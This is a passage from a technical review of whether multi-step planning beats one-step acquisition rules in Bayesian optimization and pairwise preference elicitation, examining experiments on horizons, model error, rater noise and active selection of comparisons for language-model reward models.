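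Planning also helps only if the planning problem is solved well. The older two-step method with nested searches estimates the same quantity as the two-step tree, but it averaged 0.524, worse than not planning.

The differences were smaller on seven tasks that were more realistic, such as tuning neural networks and pushing objects with a robot. Expected improvement, the one-step rule, averaged 0.717, and a three-step planner with one imagined value for each later stage averaged 0.751. The methods were almost equal on the four tasks where the one-step rule scored above 0.8. On the other three, planning raised the average from 0.448 to 0.520, but four-fifths of that gain came from a single task, tuning a network on breast cancer data.

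Lee and colleagues tested rollout with horizons of two, four and six, and also found that its benefit depended on the function. Rollout helped on the Ackley and Rastrigin functions, which have many local optima. On the Branin function, every horizon did about equally well. On a bowl-shaped function with a single minimum, expected improvement converged within ten evaluations and longer horizons did worse. Rollout explores more than expected improvement does, which helps a search escape local optima but wastes evaluations on a simple bowl.

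They also tested the less computationally demanding method, which uses simulation only to choose among several one-step rules. On four synthetic functions, it roughly matched or beat the best of those rules. When tuning networks on four datasets, it had a lower average error than any rule it was compared with, although it wasn't the best on every dataset. This makes it useful to a developer who doesn't know which one-step rule suits the problem.

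### Model error and the choice of horizon

A planner simulates future answers with its own model, so the model's errors can affect the decision more with each extra step. Lee and colleagues isolated this effect in a one-dimensional test with seven evaluations per run. The planner's kernel had a length-scale of 0.2. When the functions came from the same GP, planners with longer horizons did better, up to the maximum of five steps. When the functions came from a much smoother or much rougher GP, the order reversed and the one-step rule did best. These length-sc errors were large, a factor of four, and a planner that re-estimated its kernel after each answer could have corrected some of them.

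Yue and Al Kontar (2020), in *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?*, proposed choosing a new horizon before each evaluation. Their rule compares the benefit of looking further with a bound ē on the model's error. Let φ(i) be the benefit from the i-th step, α a discount factor between 0 and 1, and n the number of evaluations left. The rule picks the smallest horizon j, starting from two, for which

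Σᵢ₌₂ʲ αⁱ⁻² φ(i) > ē · (1 − αⁿ)/(1 − α).

If no horizon up to some maximum meets the condition, the planner looks only one step ahead.

This formula doesn't quite match the argument for it. Suppose that α is 0.9, ten evaluations remain, each step has a benefit of 1 and the maximum horizon is five. The horizon is then two steps for an error bound of 0.1, three for 0.2 and four for 0.4, but only one for 0.6. A larger error bound therefore lengthens the plan until the horizon drops to one step. This happens because the right-hand side includes errors over all the remaining evaluations, however short the plan is.

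The rule nevertheless did well in their experiments, where it usually chose short horizons. Yue and Al Kontar used the knowledge gradient as the base rule for rollout and ran each method 30 times on each of five standard functions. The average scores across the functions were:

| Horizon | Average score |
|---|---|
| One step (knowledge gradient) | 0.807 |
| Fixed at two | 0.836 |
| Fixed at three | 0.806 |
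| Fixed at four | 0.704 |
| Fixed at five | 0.673 |
| Chosen before each evaluation | 0.867 |

Planning with a fixed horizon of two steps helped a little, three steps made no difference, and longer horizons made results much worse. The adaptive rule's advantage depended on the discount factor, α. The rule averaged 0.867 with α at 0.9, but only 0.797 with α at 0.6, slightly below the one-step rule. A developer would have to choose α without knowing which value works best.

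Later work also favors short horizons for rollout. *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024) reports that longer rollouts were not reliably better and recommends horizons of two or three. Its multi-step trees tended to improve as the horizon grew, especially on real-world benchmarks, but they needed more computation. Trees may benefit more from longer horizons because they can find plans that rollout misses, though a wrong model can still lead them to poor plans.

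Belakaria and colleagues tried planning horizons of two, four, six and eight steps on problems with several competing goals, and performance fell slightly as the horizon grew. Nwankwo and Bindel compared one-step and multi-step versions of the same base rule and found that no version was consistently best. Their hardware limited their experiments, but they concluded that the horizon should change during the search, as Yue and Al Kontar had proposed.

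Noisy answers can remove the advantage of planning ahead, even when the plan covers only two steps. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) tested one-shot trees on noisy Ackley functions, where the optimum is 0, with 100 evaluations and ten runs per method. With five inputs, the two-step knowledge gradient reached −5.19 and the one-step version −5.58, a difference within the margin of error. With ten inputs, the two-step version was clearly worse, at −7.61 against −5.74. Two-step expected improvement reached only −16.87 with five inputs and −19.69 with ten, no better than a one-step version. The choice between expected improvement and the knowledge gradient therefore mattered far more than adding a second step.

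Even a perfect model does not guarantee a large gain from planning. *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) gave both rules the true GP on a grid of 1,331 points and ran 50,000 searches for each number of random starting points. At the best number of starting points, planning a second step reduced the average cost of a search from 76.4 to 72.9, just under 5%. It also made the choice of starting points matter less. If planning saved labels at the same rate, the saving would exceed the break-even point of just over 2% in the earlier example with batches of 50, but not the break-even point of at least 9% when each two-minute search chose a single comparison.

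### Promised and realized value

A planner's decisions can be right according to its model and still turn out worse in the real world. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured performance in both settings in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*. In freeze-thaw optimization, a developer trains several configurations of a model a little at a time and can pause or resume any of them. The goal is to maximize the best score found minus a penalty λ for each increment of training.

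The one-step rule trains the configuration with the highest expected improvement and stops when no configuration's expected improvement exceeds λ. This can be too early, because an unprofitable increment may reveal that another one is worth buying. Before stopping, the two-step correction therefore calculates the value of training configuration i once more and then reconsidering:

(EIᵢ − λ) + E[max(0, best next EI − λ)],

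where EI is expected improvement. The first part is negative or zero whenever the one-step rule stops. If a guaranteed lower bound on the total is positive, the developer trains for one more increment. Vu and colleagues prove that this correction never lowers expected utility if the model is right.

They first measured how much the one-step rule loses according to the model. They reduced 840 stopping decisions to small problems with three configurations and two further increments each, which they could solve exactly. Stopping was optimal in 72.5% of them, and the loss from stopping was less than the cost of one increment in 89.8%. Stopping was optimal in 84% of cases at the two highest increment costs and 68% at the five lower ones. The two-step correction recovered 99.2% of the value lost by the one-step rule. In problems with two configurations and three increments each, it recovered 85.5%,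 because some of the value lay more than two steps ahead.

The results on recorded training curves were much less favorable. Vu and colleagues used 59 tasks from three benchmarks and seven values of λ, giving 21 combinations of benchmark and cost. The correction significantly raised utility in two combinations and lowered it in three. The largest significant gain was 0.36 percentage points, on the PD1 benchmark. The three losses were about 0.05 points each, all on another benchmark, LCBench. In theory the correction could not lower utility on average, so these losses show that the model's predictions of the benefit from extra training were inaccurate.

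Improving the model raised utility more reliably than adding a second step did. Vu and colleagues compared three models that differed in how much they learned about one configuration from the training curves of others. Each of the two increases in sharing raised the one-step rule's average utility, with significant gains in 8 and 13 of the 21 combinations, respectively, and no significant losses. A developer with limited engineering time might therefore do better to work on the model. However, this experiment tested planning only for the decision to stop, and the one-step rule chose which configuration to train until then.

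### Observations that pay off later

Planning has a clearer advantage when one observation shows which others are worth buying. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) studies predictions where each piece of information costs money, such as a patient's medical tests. A cheap screening test may reveal nothing directly about the diagnosis but show which expensive test would. A one-step rule that values tests only by their immediate effect on the prediction would assign no value to buying the screening test.

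They trained a neural network to choose whole sequences of purchases and compared it with three one-step methods and four other nonmyopic methods. Four of the 12 datasets were synthetic and built to contain such delayed benefits. The scores below summarize predictive performance across different levels of spending, for methods that could spend more on difficult cases than on easy ones:

| Method | Synthetic data | Real data |
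|---|---|---|
| Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani's planner | 0.894 | 0.705 |
| Best one-step method | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Other nonmyopic methods | 0.657–0.895 | 0.623–0.687 |

Planning's gain over the best one-step method was 0.230 on the synthetic data and 0.023 on the real data. When every case had the same spending limit, the gain on real data shrank to 0.003. Planning did help on some real datasets. On two medical datasets, the planner learned to use early screening measurements to select later tests, and it balanced cost and accuracy better than the one-step methods.

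However, three of the four other nonmyopic methods scored below all three one-step methods on real data. The methods also differed in how they trained their networks, so the results don't isolate the effect of planning further ahead.

In reward modeling, a comparison would have a similar delayed benefit if it showed whether a rater cares more about brevity or warmth, and the developer could then ask about whichever matters more. But as in the earlier example about response length, a one-step rule with a broader objective would already assign some value to that first comparison.

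A tight budget can also make planning useful. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) tested a planner for scientific experiments with a limit on total spending. In one setting, deeper planning had the lowest error and the one-step version had the highest. With larger budgets and longer series of experiments, the one-step version did as well as deeper planning, because the spending limit affected only the last few choices.

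### Giving both rules the same computation

A planner usually evaluates many more possibilities than a one-step rule, so it might do better only because it searches more. A fair test gives both the same amount of computation. *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception* (Yildiz and Raja, 2026) does this for a robot arm that moves a camera to see a partly hidden object. The planner evaluates ten sequences of three views, moves the camera to the first view in the best sequence, then plans again.

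In a simulation with a coffee mug behind several panels, they compared this planner with a one-step version that considered 30 single views. Both therefore evaluated 30 imagined views before each move. After 20 real views, the results were:

| Views per sequence | Sequences considered | Share of target region seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 63.8% |
| 2 | 10 | 37.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 36.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 34.5% |

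The extra computation didn't help the one-step version, so the three-step planner's advantage came from considering the views together. The two-step planner did barely better than the one-step version, so an experiment limited to two steps would have shown almost none of this benefit.

This is still weak evidence about preference comparisons. The test covered a single arrangement of panels, and the score included a penalty for moving the camera, which has no equivalent in choosing a comparison. The one-step version moved the camera 2.75 meters in total with ten candidates but only 0.64 meters with 30, probably because it found more views close to its current position and stayed behind the panels.

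The advantage also disappeared when the target was easier to see. On a tomato plant without added panels, a different one-step method revealed 95.7% of the target region and the three-step planner revealed 92.8%. The one-step method evaluated 20 views over the whole run, and the planner evaluated 600.

A fair test for reward models should give both rules the same total budget for computation and labels, because a developer could spend the money for planning on more labels instead. In the earlier example, where planning added 10 cents to the cost of a $1 label, the one-step rule would get 10% more labels. Most of the optimization experiments above gave both rules the same number of evaluations, so they didn't test whether planning is better than buying more labels.

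### From numbers to comparisons

Model error can also make planning ahead harmful when the data are comparisons, and a wrong estimate of rater noise is enough. In the earlier choice between A and B, the expected gap was 0.5, its variance was 0.5 and two votes for B justified a switch. If the rater noise σ is 1, the two-step plan gains 0.034 on average. If σ is actually 2, B wins two votes by mistake much more often, and the same plan loses 0.015 on average, even before labeling costs. A one-step developer who simply picks A avoids that loss.

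Longer horizons probably also bring diminishing returns with comparisons, but the number of steps at which this happens may differ. Suppose a reward gap has mean 0 and variance 9, and the noise variance is 1. A numerical report of the gap provides 1.66 bits of information, while a vote provides 0.67. Four votes therefore reveal much less than four measurements, and a planner may need a longer horizon before the answers change its decision. Experiments with numbers may therefore understate the benefit of planning for comparisons, as the worthless first votes in the last section also suggest.

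The difference in goals, however, means that planning should help less in reward model training. In most of these experiments, the goal is to find one best point and the one-step rule is expected improvement, so part of the gain from planning comes from exploring more. A one-step rule that maximizes information about the whole reward function already explores, which leaves less room for that gain.

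Budgets also differ greatly. In Jiang and colleagues' synthetic tests, four steps made up between 4% and 10% of a run. With 5,000 labels, four steps are less than 0.1% of the budget, so even a four-step planner would leave almost all the remaining labels out of its calculation.

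## Simulated experiments with pairwise comparisons

Few simulations test planning when each answer is a choice between two options. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to find the best option over a series of comparisons, and Wang and colleagues used a tree search to learn a person's preferences in general. Both planners usually beat the one-step rules, but they also differed from those rules in ways other than how far ahead they planned.

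### A network trained on whole series

Zhang and colleagues tested their network, PABBO, against random selection and five one-step rules that use GPs. The GP rules included a version of EUBO, two versions of expected improvement, and a rule that draws two reward functions from the posterior and compares the best option under each. They ran every method 30 times per task with different starting pairs, and the simulated raters never made mistakes.

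Some tasks used standard test functions or functions drawn from a GP. Others involved choosing settings for machine learning models, where the simulated rater preferred whichever setting had performed better in past experiments. Two tasks used human data, one on 85 candies with their sugar content and price, and one on 100 kinds of sushi with four features each. The rater was simulated in these tasks too, and for sushi it followed scores averaged over many people.

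| Task | PABBO's result |
|---|---|
| Three standard functions, one or two inputs | First on all three |
| Functions drawn from a GP | About level with the best GP rule |
| Model settings, six or nine inputs | First on average, by a small margin |
| Model settings, 16 inputs | Second |
| Candy | Second |
| Sushi | Third |
| Hartmann function, six inputs | Behind most GP rules |

On the candy and sushi datasets, every method's results varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues think PABBO did poorly on the Hartmann function because the function's many local optima make it unlike the functions PABBO was trained on.

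PABBO chose pairs much faster than the GP rules, but training it took 10 hours for functions with one input and 29 hours for functions with four, on up to five graphics processors. At $3 an hour per processor, the longer training run costs up to $435, which would buy 435 labels at $1 each. A developer can spread this cost over many tasks with the same number of inputs.

Several things besides planning could explain PABBO's wins. It learned its own model of the functions along with its rule for choosing pairs. Zhang and colleagues added a bowl shape to each training function to give it a clear optimum. The network could learn this shape, but the GP rules had no information about it. PABBO also did better after training on functions from several kernels than from one, with no change in how far ahead it planned. González and colleagues likewise found that how their model handled correlations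 was key to needing fewer comparisons.

PABBO also had access to the true values of its training functions, which a developer working with human raters would never see. Replacing these values with rankings still gave decent results, but the published test covers only one function with a single input.

The scoring also favored PABBO. Each method's score depended on the best option it had shown the rater, even if the answers didn't reveal which option that was. For example, after comparing A with B and C with D, a developer knows the two winners but not which is better. PABBO's training rewarded it for this same measure, while the GP rules had other objectives. On the simpler functions, random selection often beat some of the GP rules, so PABBO beating those rules there is weak evidence for planning.

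### What the discount test measures

The closest test to a controlled comparison of horizons varies PABBO's discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rounds count during training. Zhang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 1 on the one-dimensional Forrester function, keeping the network and the training functions the same. With a low γ, the search improved faster at first but did worse over the whole run. Values below 0.5 hurt performance, possibly because the rewards became too sparse to learn from. Zhang and colleagues recommend a value close to 1 when the final result matters most, and used 0.98 in their main experiments.

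Planning should produce this pattern, but so could the way the network was trained. To plan, training has to credit each choice with the rewards of all later rounds. Zhang and colleagues say they want to maximize the total reward over the series, but the loss they print is

L = −Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · rₜ · log πₜ,

where rₜ is the highest true value shown by round t and πₜ is the probability that the network gave to the pair it chose in that round. This formula credits each choice only with the reward of its own round.

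If one opening pair leads to a reward of 0.2 and then 1, and another leads to 0.5 and then 0.6, the discounted totals with γ at 0.98 are 1.18 and 1.09, so a planner should choose the first pair. The printed formula counts only the immediate reward for the opening choice, 0.2 or 0.5, so it favors the second pair.

If the program follows the printed formula, γ only controls how much each round counts in training, not foresight. At γ = 0.5, the tenth round has 0.2% of the weight of the first, so the network would learn to choose well in early rounds but learn very little about later ones. That would also produce fast early progress and poor later results. If the program does credit later rewards to earlier choices, the test shows a real benefit from planning, but only on one simple function with a rater who never makes mistakes.

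Another test provides weak evidence of planning: PABBO did better when its input included the share of the budget already used. In theory, this number shouldn't help a one-step rule, because the value of the next answer alone doesn't depend on how many comparisons remain. However, the number might have helped by making the network easier to train.

### Noisy answers and the wrong noise level

Wu and Gardner simulated raters who make mistakes, which PABBO's experiments left out. They compared their exact knowledge gradient with EUBO, expected improvement and random selection on six functions with two to seven inputs. Each run started with four pairs per input, spread evenly over the range, and then used the rule being tested to choose 100 comparisons. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

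They set the noise separately for each function. A rater comparing two options from the top 1% of the range erred 10% of the time in one set of tests and 30% of the time in the other. They scored each rule by how far its model's pick fell short of the optimum. This measure is stricter than the one for PABBO, because a rule gets no credit for showing the rater a good option unless its model also identifies that option as good.

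At the lower noise level, the knowledge gradient beat all the other rules on five of the six functions. At the higher level, it still beat nearly all of them. Expected improvement was competitive with the knowledge gradient and EUBO, although it was designed for numerical scores.

All these rules are one-step, so the results don't directly test planning, but they do affect which baseline a planner should be compared with. EUBO ignores noise in the next answer, so a planner that models noise could beat it even if looking further ahead didn't help. The exact knowledge gradient is a fairer baseline when answers are noisy.

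In Wu and Gardner's earlier case, on a two-input version of the Levy function, EUBO finished slightly closer to the optimum than the knowledge gradient. The knowledge gradient assumed too much noise, so it treated comparisons between similar options as unreliable and avoided them. This cause is more informative than the result itself, which is weak evidence about which rule is better.

In principle, the model can compensate for a σ that is too high by increasing the scale of its rewards. But no finite scale is large enough to match a rater who never errs, and Wu and Gardner's prior also makes very large scales unlikely.

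A rule that assumes too much rater noise chooses pairs of less similar options, because it undervalues comparisons between similar options much more than others. Suppose two options have the same expected reward and the gap between their rewards has a variance of 0.25. If the rater never errs, a comparison is worth 0.20, but a rule that assumes σ = 1 values it at 0.09, less than half as much. If the gap has a variance of 4, the comparison is worth 0.80 and the rule values it at 0.71, only 11% too low. Near the optimum, the rule often needs to compare similar options.

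A deeper tree uses the same σ for every imagined answer, so the error grows along each path. For the pair with a variance of 0.25, a planner that assumes σ = 1 predicts that two raters will agree 56% of the time and that three raters will all agree 35% of the time. If raters never err, they always agree, so the planner would request second answers that add no information.

Planning can still beat looking one step ahead despite this error. In the earlier choice between A and B, a planner with σ = 1 needed two votes for B before switching. If raters never err, one vote is enough to identify the better option and is worth 0.100. A one-step rule with σ wrongly set to 1 assigns that vote zero value and never requests it. The two-step planner, with the same wrong σ, requests the vote and gains the full 0.100. However, it uses 1.24 comparisons on average when one would be enough, because it requests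 another whenever the first vote goes to B. It also values each comparison at about 0.025 at most, although each one is really worth about 0.08.

The opposite error is worse in this example. Assuming too much noise wastes comparisons, while assuming too little leads to wrong decisions, as in the earlier calculation. A developer who wants to plan several steps ahead should therefore estimate the noise first, for example by repeating some comparisons.

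### Learning a whole reward function for a robot

The experiments so far measure how well a method finds one good option, but a reward model has to be accurate over many. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, tested one-step rules for both goals on simulated robots. The reward depended on four features for driving a car, two for tossing a capsule into a basket and ten for swimming. For each task, they asked a simulated user up to 200 questions, each about a pair of movements from a pool of 1,000.

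Their main rule chose the pair of movements with the most mutual information about the whole reward function. A restricted version required one of the two to be the current favorite. They also tested random selection and a form of Thompson sampling, which compares the winner of the last question with the best movement under a reward function drawn from the posterior.

The restricted rule was poor at learning the reward function as a whole but better at finding the best movement, at least initially. In the driving task, averaged over 50 runs, it got close to the best movement sooner than the main rule, but the main rule ended up closer. The restricted rule can miss good movements whose reward it underestimates. In the swimming task, it stayed ahead for all 200 questions, and in the tossing task the two rules were about equal.

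In the driving experiment, the main rule did worse early and better later, which is the pattern expected from planning several steps ahead, even though it looked only one step ahead. Its broader objective led it to explore, which eventually helped it find the best movement. This supports the earlier argument that a one-step rule with a broad goal can provide some of the benefits of a longer horizon.

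Thompson sampling did worse than both mutual information rules in the driving task once it had enough data, and eventually in the swimming task too. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it often compared movements with similar rewards, which made the simulated user's answers noisier and less informative.

The main rule took about 83 seconds per question because it scored all 499,500 pairs from a pool of 1,000 movements. A full two-step search would repeat this scoring for both answers to every possible first question, which would take about 2.6 years per question asked. The restricted rule scored only 999 pairs and took 0.12 seconds, so a two-step version would take about four minutes, plus the time to update the posterior after each imagined answer. Restricting the pairs would therefore make planning feasible, but this particular restriction suits finding the best option rather than training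 a reward model.

The measured benefit of selecting questions also depended on the test set. Most movements in the pool were uninteresting, such as a car rolling slightly back and forth, so Bıyık and colleagues tested their models on a more varied selection. They warn that if the test set contains too many uninteresting movements, random selection can look as good as the main rule or better. Tests of a planner for language model comparisons could have the same problem if most test prompts were easy and the planner's advantage was on hard ones.

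Their mini-golf study with ten people, mentioned earlier, also included a linear reward model, which separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the model. After answering the questions, each person watched the robot make the shot that each learned reward function rated highest, and scored it from 1 to 9. As Bıyık and colleagues reported in 2020, the results were:

| Reward model | Questions | Held-out choices predicted | Average score for the shot |
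|---|---|---|---|
| GP | Mutual information | 74% | 6.9 |
| GP | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Mutual information | 62% | 3.4 |

Replacing the linear model with the GP raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, as much as replacing random questions with ones chosen by mutual information. The scores for the shots suggest that the model mattered more than the choice of questions, because people preferred shots from the GP with random questions to those from the linear model with questions chosen by mutual information. The linear model could only learn that shooting harder or softer, or further left or right, was better, so it could never prefer a target in the middle.

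The GP is more flexible than the linear model, but it learned more slowly when the true reward in the swimming simulation was a weighted sum of the ten features. These results suggest that a developer should find a suitable reward model before adding a multi-step planner, because planning further ahead can't make up for a model that can't represent what people want.

### A tree search over eight questions

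Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of planning for a broad goal. They wanted to learn how a person weighs several criteria, such as price and quality, when comparing options. Their problems had six to ten options and two to five criteria, with up to eight questions. The planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible questions step by step and spends most of its effort on the parts that look promising:

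1. Starting from the current question, follow the branches with the best scores until reaching a point where some questions are still untried. A branch's score is its average result so far plus a bonus for having few trials.
2. Add one of the untried questions to the tree.
3. Fill the remaining rounds with random questions, simulate the answers and calculate how much the posterior variance falls.
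4. Add this result to the averages of all the questions on the path.

When the search reaches its limit, the planner selects the first question with the best average. It repeats the whole search after the real answer arrives.

Wang and colleagues compared the planner with two one-step rules, versions of both rules that searched deeper, another existing rule and random selection. They measured three kinds of remaining uncertainty: the variance of the posterior, uncertainty about which option would win each comparison, and uncertainty about each option's rank. On average, the planner left the least uncertainty on all three measures, and random selection did worst. The planner's advantage usually grew with the number of questions.

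The planner was designed to reduce variance but also did best on the other two measures, which is encouraging for planning. One of the one-step rules was designed to reduce uncertainty about which option would win each comparison, and the planner reduced that uncertainty more.

However, the planner used a different objective, so it is hard to tell how much the longer horizon contributed. The planner also beat the deeper versions of the one-step rules, so looking past the next answer can't be the whole explanation. It was already ahead after two questions, when a long horizon has had little time to help. A cleaner test would keep the search and objective the same and change only the horizon.

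The search was also less adaptive than the full recursion. In the published algorithm, the tree branches on questions but not on answers, so each path is a fixed list of questions with results averaged over simulated answers. The planner can change its list after a real answer, but it doesn't account for this when planning. It is therefore closer to the batch methods described earlier than to a full tree. Eight options give 28 pairs and 3.1 million possible sets of eight questions, so the search can try only some of them even without branching on answers.

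The planner also treated noise inconsistently. Wang and colleagues' model gives every option a value between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula they use to update the posterior, the better option wins at most 73% of the time. But the planner forecasts an answer by counting how often each option has the higher value among samples from the posterior, as if people never erred. If A is ahead by 0.2 in 90% of the samples and behind by 0.2 in the rest, the planner gives A a 90% chance of winning, while the update formula implies 54%. The planner would therefore give too little weight to what it might learn if B won.

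Finally, a model can become confident in a wrong answer, so lower uncertainty doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A better test of a reward model would be how well it predicts choices that nobody has collected yet.

### Savings without a planner

Recent work on comparisons has continued to improve one-step rules. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, study how to find the best of several alternatives by asking a person how many times better one is than another. After each answer, their rule ranks the alternatives again and compares the leader with the highest-ranked alternative it hasn't yet faced. They also tested a more elaborate version that picks the comparison expected to most reduce the chance of a wrong choice. They say this version isn't a full Bayesian look-ahead, because it ignores how the next answer could change the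 estimates.

The experiments measured the benefit of adapting by comparing the main rule with one that kept its first ranking throughout. Ranking again after every answer, which requires no planning, helped most when there were many alternatives and few comparisons.

In simulations, their stopping rule also saved 11% to 36% of the comparisons that the budget allowed beyond the initial set. The rule calculates an upper limit on the probability that the leader is more than 5% worse than the best alternative, and stops the run when that limit falls to 10%. The leader was more than 5% worse in at most 9.5% of the runs that the rule stopped.

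Savings of this size would exceed the 9% required of a two-step search in the earlier example with $1 labels, and achieving them takes very little computation. They may not carry over to reward models, which must score many responses accurately and learn from less informative answers.

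## Experiments on language model reward models

Experiments with language models are much closer to real reward model training, but none in this section includes a multi-step planner. They compare one-step rules with random selection or with each other. The results show how much the choice of pairs to label matters, which affects how much planning could help. If a one-step rule barely beats random selection, the pairs may all be about equally useful, leaving a planner little to gain. Or the rule may be scoring the wrong thing, and a planner that used the same score would make the same mistake.

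### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports the largest saving. Fewer than 20,000 labels were enough to match what ordinary RLHF achieved with 200,000. The team trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model using a simulated rater. The simulator scored each response with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, then chose between responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The team evaluated the trained model by how often the same simulator preferred its responses to the original model's.

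The team compared four procedures:

- **Offline RLHF** is the usual process, which buys all the labels on responses from the original language model.
- **Periodic RLHF** repeats this process after every 25,600 labels, with new responses from the latest language model.
- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 labels. It generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts and buys one comparison per prompt, between two random responses.
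- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF, except that it buys the comparison with the highest variance of the choice probability across an ensemble.

The ensemble's 100 small networks add less than 5% more parameters, so this rule takes little extra computation. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

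The tenfold saving compares information-directed exploration with offline RLHF, so it includes the benefit of updating both models continually. Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF isolates the benefit of choosing pairs, but the team published that comparison only as curves, without figures for the number of labels saved. Online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF even with random pairs, so choosing pairs can't account for the whole saving. Earlier online methods collapsed after enough training, and the team prevented this by adding a small positive number to every training signal.

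The team also projects that a million labels would match a billion labels of offline RLHF. This projection extends fitted curves far beyond the data, since the offline experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels.

In a smaller experiment, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) measured the benefit of choosing comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* used a tiny language model, Pythia-70M, with a larger reward model as the rater. The Laplace approximation, applied to the last layer of the reward model being trained (about 512 parameters), gave a distribution over plausible rewards. The selection rule samples rewards from this distribution and takes the response with the highest one. It then picks a second response that is strong, or one whose comparison with the first is hard to predict, or balances the two criteria. The baseline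 compared two random responses from the same language model.

With 1,400 labels, the best mixture predicted 59.7% of test choices and the baseline 56.1%, averaged over three runs. All five mixtures beat the baseline. With 3,500 labels, the best setting reached 63.5% and the baseline 54.9%, but each setting was run only once. The baseline did worse than with 1,400 labels, so luck probably had a large effect, although the test set was also different. Still, even the worst of the five settings beat the baseline by 3.8 percentage points. This is reasonable evidence that choosing which pairs to label can help a reward model, at least a small one that is only slightly more accurate than chance.

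### Uncertain pairs and useful training data

A much larger comparison had mixed results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses to about 60,000 prompts from 30 language models, which ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a rule chose one of the 435 possible pairs of responses. A large language model judged the pair by scoring each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and preferring the one with the higher average.

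The rules used an ensemble of small networks on top of an existing reward model, which they updated after every 64 comparisons. Four of them were:

- **InfoMax** picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the choice probability.
- **Double Thompson sampling** compares the winners of two random draws of the rewards.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair in which one response could most convincingly beat the other, using the optimistic end of the confidence interval.
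- **DRTS** compares the best response in one random draw with the worst in another.

Melikidze and colleagues also tested MaxMinLCB, which looks for a response that beats all others even under pessimistic assumptions and pairs it with its strongest competitor. DeltaQwen, a rule that needs no judge, always marks the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred over the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

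They then trained a new reward model on each set of labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. Separately, they used the same labels to fine-tune a language model directly and averaged its improvement over four benchmarks. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting model, along with the judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected responses:

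| Rule | Reward model gain | Fine-tuning gain | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 | 0.016 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.100 | 0.137 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

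Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found strong responses, but the pairs they chose were poor training data. Most of these pairs compared two excellent responses, so the labels contained little information about what makes a response bad. Both rules did worse than random selection on both tests.

InfoMax kept choosing responses from small, older models because their erratic quality made them hard to predict. The ensemble was confident about large models' responses, which were nearly always good. The reward model trained on InfoMax's selections scored 0.019 higher than the one trained on random selections, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. In fine-tuning, InfoMax did clearly worse than random selection.

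DeltaUCB's lead in reward modeling is less certain than the table suggests. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, about the same as the 0.278 for random selection. DeltaUCB's result in the table is about five standard deviations above its five-seed average, so something other than the seed probably differed. Tuning may have contributed to the lead, because Melikidze and colleagues searched for the best settings for each rule that used the ensemble, while random selection had none to tune.

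The standard deviation between seeds was 0.011 for DeltaUCB and 0.025 for DRTS. Single runs of two equally good rules would therefore often differ by 0.02, so the significance threshold is lenient. The advantage of pairs with a large gap in quality is much clearer for fine-tuning, where DeltaUCB and DRTS averaged gains of 0.101 and 0.114 over the five seeds, compared with 0.046 for random selection.

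This success seems to contradict the information formulas, under which a predictable answer adds little information. One likely explanation is that one model chose the pairs and another learned from them. The ensemble was built on an existing reward model, so it could often predict which response would win. The new reward model started without this knowledge, and at first it gave each response in a pair close to a 50% chance of winning. The weight w = p(1 − p) in the Fisher information is then about 0.25 for every pair, so the most informative pairs are those whose features differ most. This advantage should shrink as the new model learns. Another explanation, from Melikidze and colleagues, is that large gaps give a less noisy training signal than closely matched pairs of strong responses.

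### Where random selection did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from choosing pairs. However, they used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model itself to make preferred responses more likely, without training a separate reward model. Their experiments covered four language models with up to seven billion parameters, three types of prompts and several AI judges.

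The experiments tested a single two-stage rule. It first selects the prompts for which the language model's responses are least predictable. Among these, it selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, a measure of how much more likely training has made a response. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, model and judge. With GPT-5 as the judge, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version. When trained on the rule's pairs, it won 49.0%, which is no improvement over the starting version.

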